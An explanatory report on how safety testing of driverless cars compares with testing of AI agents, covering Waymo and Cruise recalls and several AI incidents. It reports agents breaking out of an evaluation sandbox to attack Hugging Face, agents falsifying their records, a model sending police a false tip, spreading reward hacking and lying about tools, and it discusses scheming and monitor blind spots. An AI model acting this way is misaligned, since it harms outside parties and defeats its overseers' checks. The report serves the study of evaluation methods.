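Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. The following April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), says the software failed to recognise the construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

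Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better and slow down when the car might be in one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo sent out another update on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

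California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November, Waymo filed a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. It had no permanent fix yet and reported no collisions or injuries from these events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Roadworks are easy to foresee, so this was another known situation that Waymo had tested poorly. It then believed at least twice that it had dealt with the problem well enough to keep driving. Both updates may have helped, but construction crews can close a lane with signs, cones, barriers or parked trucks in many different layouts, and software that can handle the layouts from April and May may still fail on a new one.

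These failures were correlated. Of the 24 entries described in the two recalls, 15 happened on just three days. Copies of the same software that reach the same closure are likely to make the same mistake, so a fleet can drive for weeks without a failure and then have seven in a day.

As an interim remedy, Waymo shrank its cars' operational design domain by taking them off freeways. It had taken a similar step earlier in 2026, after finding that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. In that case, according to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix.

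The other November recall involved a Waymo car that was following a police officer's hand signals at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A collision followed. Developers would expect both hand signals and blocked views, but may never have tested a view that becomes blocked partway through a signal. This resembles the unfamiliar combinations of ordinary things that Koopman warned about.

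### The Cruise crash

The crash that came closest to being unforeseen involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

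Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of traffic after a minor side collision, which is a sensible response. The woman's legs were in the cameras' view, but the software did not track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

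Cruise recalled 950 cars and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Testers would have to drive between 30 million and 300 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing one, so ordinary road testing was very unlikely to reveal the problem in time. Engineers could still have found it without imagining this exact sequence. They could have asked what the car should do after any impact if it can't tell where the other person is, and the safer answer would usually have been to stay still.

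Cruise's first reports to federal regulators left out the dragging. According to the California State Assembly, the company lost its permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. General Motors later stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

At least by the companies' own accounts, the Cruise crash and Waymo's school-bus and construction-zone failures all happened when a rule that made sense in one situation took over in another. Cruise's car and Waymo's cars at school buses moved out of the way of traffic when they should have stayed still. On the freeway, Waymo's software could steer away from one hazard and into a closed lane. Lists of scenarios tend to miss such conflicts because each rule can pass its own tests. Developers can look for them by setting up situations in which two rules conflict.

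### A good average and a dangerous gap

None of these recalls shows that Waymo's crash figures are wrong. The school-bus fault and the closed-lane entries caused no reported collisions, so they did not raise the crash rate. Even if one of the cars that passed a school bus had seriously injured a child, Waymo's count of serious crashes would have risen only from about three to four, and its reported reduction would have fallen from 95% to 93%.

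The Atlanta video was a better guide than the crash rate to how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses. That one incident led NHTSA to suspect there were others, and Waymo later confirmed a defect in the software running on all 3,067 of its affected cars. After the IIHS study, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state highway safety offices, said these technologies should be judged on data from millions of miles and not on a single viral video. That is the right way to judge whether robotaxis make city streets safer overall.

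Waymo's cars might still pass school buses less often than human drivers do, five of whom did so that January morning in Austin. But a fault in shared software affects the whole fleet at once, wherever the cars meet the same situation. If the company finds the right fault, it can also fix it much faster than people lose a bad habit, since Waymo updated every car in only 12 days.

California's regulator called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety", Rivers reports, but let the cars keep driving on city streets. The evidence in Waymo's favour applies mainly to those streets. IIHS excluded freeways from its study because Waymo did not use them at the time, and Waymo has built its own human benchmarks from crashes on surface streets. The regulator therefore could not use these comparisons to judge whether Waymo's cars were safe on freeways.

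## Which parts of the car method carry over to AI agents?

A person can qualify to drive on city streets and freeways, in rain and through roadworks, by passing a written exam and spending about an hour on the road with an examiner. *AI drivers cannot just pass the road test*, an essay about driverless cars and AI programmers, points out that today's self-driving software would easily pass the same exam, yet nobody would accept the pass as proof that it could drive everywhere. Examiners trust a human candidate who passes partly because the candidate is human.

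The driving test proves very little. By the 3/n rule, an hour at 25 miles per hour without a crash shows only that the driver crashes less than about once every eight miles. American drivers have a reported crash about once every 530,000 miles. Nearly all of the examiner's confidence therefore comes from knowing that people have much the same eyes, reflexes and fear of injury, and from the records of the millions who passed before. When failing eyesight or alcohol makes a driver atypical, the authorities restrict their driving.

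Software lacks this background, but copies of the same version are identical, unlike any two people, so a test of one copy is evidence about the whole fleet. The weak step is the inference from one situation to another. An examiner who has watched a person stop behind an ordinary bus has no reason to test them with a longer one, but the same inference can fail for software. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. The software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected correct readings from the car's laser sensor, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former safety adviser at NHTSA.

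Without a shared human nature to rely on, testers can cover so many different situations that they need to extrapolate very little, which is the purpose of test miles. Alternatively, engineers can understand the software well enough to rule out strange failures, as they can for a simple shutdown system. The driving-exam essay applies the same reasoning to code. A few tests are often enough for a human programmer's work because reviewers know which mistakes people tend to make. An AI agent's mistakes may be odder, so the essay recommends far more tests, preferably generated from a formal model (a mathematical description of what the program should do). The essay gives no data on how odd these mistakes are. Developers will learn more about typical failures as agents do more work, but those lessons come from particular models and may not apply to the next one.

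### Cars and agents, point by point

| | Driverless car | AI agent | Does the car method carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded domain | Roads, speeds and weather | Only where its permissions are narrow | Partly |
| Definition of harm | Mostly crashes and injuries | Depends on the task and on who is affected | Partly |
| Human baseline | Crash records for billions of miles | Few records of human errors on the same tasks | Rarely |
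| Adversaries | Uncommon | Anyone who can write what the agent reads | No |
| Identical copies | Share every fault | Share every fault, and can pass on discoveries | Yes, with more at stake |
| Updates | From the manufacturer | From the developer, and from customers who add tools | Yes, and retesting is cheaper |
| Other agents | Meet in traffic | Exchange messages, code and assignments | Mostly not |
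| Cost of a test | High on roads, lower in simulation | Low, with many tests at once | Yes, and more easily |
| Undoing an action | Impossible after a crash | Often possible | Agents have the advantage |

Permissions can restrict an agent much as an operational design domain restricts a car, and narrow permissions also limit the open-ended inputs that make coverage figures so weak. But a car gains nothing by leaving its permitted roads, whereas an agent that can't finish its task within its permissions may be able to finish it outside them. The developer therefore also has to test whether the permissions hold when the agent tries to get around them.

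Harm is harder to count for agents because the same action can be right in one task and wrong in another. A crash is harmful whatever the passenger asked for, but a coding agent that takes a shortcut may be doing what its user wants or cheating on the task. OpenAI acknowledges that this boundary is difficult to draw during training. Agents also lack a ready-made human baseline. IIHS could take human crash rates from existing records, but Anthropic had to run its own experiment to find out how often people approve a dangerous command. Some things agents do have no human equivalent, because no employer has ever had hundreds of identical workers.

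AI agents face more adversaries than cars do, and this difference weakens claims about failure rates more than any other. Other road users are careless far more often than hostile, so last year's crash rate is a reasonable guide to next year's. But the success rate of attacks on an agent can rise as soon as somebody finds a better attack.

Shared faults already occur in cars. IEEE Spectrum describes 20 Cruise cars that lost contact with their remote operations centre at the same time and caused a large traffic jam. Cars and AI agents both receive updates, but an agent can also change without a new release from its developer. The UK government's AI Security Institute recommends retesting after significant changes such as a new tool, web search, specialised training or a longer memory for text. Customers can make some of these changes to an agent themselves, whereas robotaxi passengers don't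 usually modify the car.

The low cost of digital tests partly makes up for these drawbacks, because developers can rerun a whole test suite after each change and search old test records on a large scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during security tests that wrongly had internet access. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. The fourth case dated from January 2026 and came to light only in August, so even a large search can miss incidents if it leaves out the relevant records.

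Many of an agent's actions are also reversible. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup or discard a bad draft, and pausing an agent is usually safer than stopping a car in traffic. Sent emails, leaked passwords and payments are harder to undo. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. The same division is useful for testers, because an action that nobody can undo needs a much lower failure rate.

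### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack by giving tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI turned off safeguards that are present in the versions customers use. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by the AI evaluation organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research.

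The agents reached some of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. They were mostly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents had already found a general way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, a check OpenAI had never turned on.

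Testing a single agent could have revealed the tendency behind the attack. On 8 May, an agent in a training run faced a task that depended on files it couldn't reach, and tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI later reviewed training records and found that this kind of probing had increased during a run that contributed to the main model in the attack. After the incident, OpenAI built a test for the tendency to compromise outside systems. A developer could run such a test on one agent at a time, with impossible tasks and generous time limits. Agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board, so short tests would have underestimated the problem.

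The same test would have missed what the agents could do together. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. A capability limit measured on one agent therefore doesn't apply to hundreds that can communicate.

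It is less clear how readily an ordinary agent would join such a group. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Only 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched found it. The 90% figure therefore describes agents that were already misbehaving, and is weak evidence of how the others would behave.

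We also can't tell from the attack how often OpenAI's products would do something similar. In OpenAI's later tests, the model's tendency to compromise outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary, and they come from an attack whose details OpenAI already knew. Still, they show why testers should remove a model's safeguards when measuring its maximum ability but leave them on when estimating how often it will fail for customers.

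The investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI working on seven questions agreed with the company in advance. OpenAI set the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. The investigators had no access to the main model, and they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the evidence. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* also appeared, objected to the narrow scope and to OpenAI's control over publication. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity in a sample of messages. The account of the agents' reasoning is less reliable. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts also contained false records of what an agent had done. The false records that investigators found were small and obvious experiments,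 but car testers have never had to check whether a car was altering its own logs.

### A false tip to the police

A large group of agents harmed Hugging Face, but a single agent can also cause harm that a test would miss. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that ran commands on a server with flawed software, submitted a sensitive form, and accessed data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

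Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. When it reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, it sent the police an invented tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam, and nobody investigated it.

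A test of one model could have found this failure at low cost. Engineers could copy a police tip form onto a closed network and run the agent on it thousands of times. Scoring the results would be harder. The agent's job was to carry out example tasks, so an automatic checker might well record a completed form as a success. The harm arises because a detective receives the real form, and the tester has to have thought of that to
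 count the submission as a failure. Car testing avoids this problem because a simulated collision is still recognizable as a collision.

Testing on live websites is more realistic, but it puts people at risk who never agreed to take part. Carmakers face the same problem on public roads and usually begin with an operator who can take the wheel. Anthropic had no one monitoring its test that closely, since it took about two months to detect and report the tip. It has now turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects the public but makes the tests less realistic.

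### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how other agents' work changes a model's behaviour. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, about 80% of which ran OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. Vaid instructed agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Agents that made the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating.

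When gpt-5.6-luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and let them open a shared file of their teammates' earlier programs. The file labelled every program, including the faulty one, "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some of the difference between lone agents and teams came from the instructions. Even in the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence explaining that programs would be accepted if they passed the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. Without it, only four out of 68 team agents with an empty file did. A cleaner experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the file:

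| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% cheated |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

Catching a cheat didn't always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 172 agents then saw a cheat in the file, nearly always labelled "rejected", and 59 of them cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the file already showed it as accepted.

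Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the programs of six neighbours. The share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. This comparison is weaker evidence than the planted files because Vaid did not choose which agents would see a cheat, except for the planted cheater's neighbours. The habit also faded in the networks, where none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. In a separate experiment, agents that went on to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if not.

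The results differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. If those runs were independent, they would support the claim that it cheats less than about 4% of the time. But most of Vaid's experiments repeated 14 problems six times, and 14 separate trials would only support a rate below about 20%. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model cheats less may depend on the set-up.

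Vaid concludes that evaluating agents in isolation misses this kind of misbehaviour. A test in an empty folder does miss it, but many of the experiments needed only one live agent and a planted file. A developer can run the same test before release and repeat it with a single word changed, whereas no one could repeat a situation in traffic with only one detail changed. But the developer can't know what a customer's shared files will contain after agents have been adding to them for months.

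Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that discovered a cheat for itself while working on mathematical proofs. The platform automatically stored every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. Both set-ups made a failed check more damaging than it would be for a lone agent, because the accepted work became an example for the other agents.

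### Is the final version too late to test?

Carmakers can concentrate on the version they are about to release, because a driving program in simulation can't hit anyone and a prototype usually goes on the road with an operator. AI companies, however, often use a new model on their own code and research before releasing it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced future systems to be used first inside the companies that build them. Apollo Research, which published that work, adds that some may never leave the company. An inspection required only for public release would come too late to prevent harm from internal use, and wouldn't happen at all for a model that is never released.

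The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence for this argument. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an inspection of the company's finished products would not have covered it.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) also supports looking earlier, because warning signs may disappear by the end of training. It focuses on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Testers could catch a scheming model if it misbehaved when it was likely to be noticed, or if they understood its reasoning well enough. The finished model might give them neither opportunity, but an earlier version might. Developers could also accidentally remove the signs without removing the goal if they repeatedly responded to alarming reasoning by training the model on better-looking examples.

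Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to test intermediate versions of the model, inspect the data and tasks used in training, and review a record of what the developer changed after each warning sign. It argues that this need not delay a release because evaluators can do the work during training, whereas tests of the final version have to wait until that version is nearly ready.

Access is a bigger obstacle than time. Training data is mostly valuable in bulk, so evaluators could study it on the developer's computers, with limits on how much they take away. But an important idea about how to train a model may fit in one sentence, and once an outsider has read it, the main protection is a confidentiality agreement. Financial auditors already work under similar conditions, but AI evaluators usually get much less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's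 internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The reviewers expect the terms of future reviews to differ.

Apollo Research plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the outcome. It also admits that it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that nobody yet knows how to test for it properly, even with perfect access. The Hugging Face attack doesn't settle whether detection is easier during training. OpenAI found warning signs in its training records, but the agents were still open about cheating in their written reasoning during the attack, so a suitable test of the later model could have found warning signs too.

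The case for testing before internal use is therefore stronger than the case for opening all training data to outsiders. Such testing is also easier to arrange. A developer can run an outside evaluator's fixed set of tests on intermediate versions and send back the results without revealing how it trained the model. Anthropic already has a review process before internal deployment. UK AISI suggests also testing a model whenever it exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks during training.

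Earlier testing helps only if somebody acts on the results. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to find agents using an improvised message board during an ExploitGym evaluation, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had already gained administrator access to the system behind the board on 26 June, but OpenAI discovered this only on 5 July, after an outage. It took the system offline, made repairs, and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days. Testing earlier also means running unfinished models more often, sometimes with their safeguards off, so the developer has to secure the test environment before the first run.

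## How well can a lab forecast a model's behaviour in use?

Developers who build tests from what they expect users to do will miss some of what users actually do. A company that already runs a popular model can do better by testing its successor on records of real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company now does this. Its method, deployment simulation, replays those conversations with the unreleased model in place of the old one and counts how often the new model misbehaves. The count serves as a forecast, which OpenAI can check by counting again after release.

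### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps, according to Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

1. Engineers draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
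4. The engineers add any important new kinds to the list and freeze the instructions for the graders, which are AI models that check each reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders check real conversations with the new model, and the engineers compare the two rates.

Suppose a user asked the old model to look up a train time. The new model receives the same request and might reply that it searched when it didn't. If the grader flags 20 such replies in a sample of 100,000, OpenAI forecasts a rate of 20 per 100,000.

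Waymo did something similar when it ran its software in simulations of real crashes. But Waymo selected crashes, whereas OpenAI samples ordinary conversations at random, so it can estimate how often a behaviour occurs in normal use. A random sample also includes kinds of request that no tester would have thought to write. Coverage depends mostly on the size of the sample and on whether the audit detects the misbehaviour in it.

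The simulation stops after one reply, because the user's next message would depend on what the new model had said. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### Testing the forecasts

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, each in the version that reasons before answering. The researchers excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered harmful content, such as hate speech or unsafe replies about self-harm, and nine covered conduct such as lying about tools.

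Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use, but did not look at the outcomes until the next day. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are weaker evidence because the researchers made them retrospectively, and knowing the results can influence how researchers set up an analysis.

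OpenAI's older method uses "Challenging Prompts", which are real conversations that previously led a model to misbehave. It covers nine of the harmful-content categories, which gives 27 comparisons between consecutive releases. The real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these comparisons. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the older method correctly predicted seven.

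Extremism accounts for part of the gap. Three of the older method's six misses were in that category, where it predicted no change because no model had failed any of its prompts. Without extremism, the newer method scores nine out of ten and the older one seven. A test that every model passes is still a weakness, and the rate of extremist content did change each time.

Across all 20 categories and three forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating the GPT-5.2 rates.

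### When "same as last time" does as well

Before seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues had predicted that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They did not. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error score was no better. Individual results varied widely:

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
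|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming that unfinished work was complete | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning called untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, reaching 21 times the forecast rate. Williams and colleagues say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

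The simulation forecast rates better than repeating the old ones did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer can't use this difference directly, since nobody knows before release which rates will change. But repeating the old rates can never predict an increase. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common, which is the kind of information a developer needs when deciding whether to release a model.

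The comparison with the older method's rate estimates also needs some caution. The simulation was more accurate in six of nine categories, and the average difference was only just statistically significant. But the researchers do not count this as a confirmed prediction, because they found and corrected a mistake in the older method's estimates after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, the simulation was more accurate in eight of the nine categories.

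The evidence on new kinds of misbehaviour is thinner. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only significant new kind that the researchers knew of in these releases. When they later ran the audit on simulated GPT-5.1 replies, the audit found the problem, so it would have done so before release. But this is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new, but that only rules out new kinds that occur more than about three times in 100,000 replies. This limit assumes that the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times.

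### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because users of the new model ask for different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model runs. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after GPT-5.4's release. They ran GPT-5.4 in the simulator on real GPT-5.4 conversations, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulator. They then compared these replies with GPT-5.4's simulated replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations, which isolated the effect of the change in conversations.

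The simulator caused most of the largest errors, including most of the 21-fold one. With a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that the simulator ran the model through different software from the live service. They have since fixed this. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts.

This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulator more easily than they can predict what users will do. But these releases were all similar chatbots, a few months apart. Changes in users' conversations had little effect here, but they may matter more for a model that people use in new ways.

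Misbehaviour rates also vary while a model is in service. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's own adjustments, such as changes to the model's standing instructions. A forecast therefore applies only to a certain period and set-up.

OpenAI has had difficulty repeating the check because, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it had changed its simulator too much to compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with what happened. GPT-5.4 is therefore the only release with a published blind test across all 20 categories. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, OpenAI compared simulations of the old and new models on the same conversations, which cancels out any error that affects both models equally. When the simulator reran GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the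 median error was 1.2-fold for harmful content and 1.5-fold for misaligned conduct, so the improved simulator is fairly accurate, at least for a model already in use.

### Agents need simulated tools

A chatbot's reply depends mostly on the conversation, which OpenAI has on record. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes its turn, and each result depends on files, websites and services that have since changed. Letting the unreleased model use the real ones during a test would be dangerous, because it could delete data or leak secrets.

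Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. The simulator could see what had happened in the original task. It also had a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to some online services. If the agent ran a command that needed only the code, the simulator could run it on the copy and return the real result.

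To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model a real and a simulated version of the same task and asked which was real. Without the extra material, the judge picked the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other. A judge's failure to see a difference also doesn't prove that the agent would behave the same way in both versions. The simulator has less relevant information to use when the new model takes a very different approach from the old one. In OpenAI's later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the judge picked the simulated version about 42% of the time.

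The GPT-5.6 simulation predicted that Sol would take more severe unwanted actions, such as deleting data without asking, than GPT-5.5 when OpenAI's staff used it for coding. OpenAI's monitoring of internal use found increases of similar size. This supports the method, but some of the replayed tasks came from staff who were already using an early version of Sol, so the forecast was made after some use had begun.

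OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar comparison, in which both models faced the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. Monitors flagged 34 severe actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to be chance. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often. The monitors also judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misconduct than Sol's did. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitors missed.

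### Does the simulation look like a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so the researchers also measured how test-like the replayed conversations were. They used GPT-5.2 for real conversations, simulated ones and a range of traditional tests. In one measure, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each record and said whether it came from real use or from a test. In the other two, monitors searched the model's reasoning:

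| Share of records | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning says that the model's alignment is under evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning discusses graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8% to 76% |

The traditional tests were recognisable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that the copy misclassified as tests mostly involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

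This is strong evidence that replayed chats avoid the most obvious signs of a test, but weaker evidence about the forecasts themselves, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. When a lab forecasts a new model's behaviour, that model has to continue from an older model's replies, and it might notice that they don't sound like its own.

Coding agents encounter more signs that they may be in a test, including the simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had shown any awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. Awareness that the models wrote down therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though a model can also suspect a test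 without writing it down. To show how such suspicions affect behaviour, researchers would need to vary them deliberately in experiments.

### Can outsiders do the same?

Private conversations are available only to the company that runs the model. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether a public collection called WildChat could replace them. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

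OpenAI's models wrote new final replies to about 100,000 of these WildChat conversations. Williams and colleagues report that forecasts from these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64% of cases, where guessing would be right half the time. Researchers could also detect calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 from the replies, at a rate similar to the real one, although the behaviour did not exist when people wrote the original messages.

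Forecasts from the public data were worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. Errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user, so the data contain little of the long, tool-based work that agents do. Outside evaluators also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which made forecasts of misaligned conduct somewhat less accurate on average.

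An outside evaluator can therefore make a rough forecast for an ordinary chatbot. Checking the forecast still requires the company's private data. So far only OpenAI has published such a check, for its own models.

### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Replaying conversations can't measure very rare behaviour. OpenAI says not to expect its method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that popular models answer billions of requests a day. At one billion replies a day, a one-in-200,000 failure would happen 5,000 times daily. By the zero-failure bound, even 200,000 sampled replies with no failures show only that the failure rate is probably below about one in 67,000.

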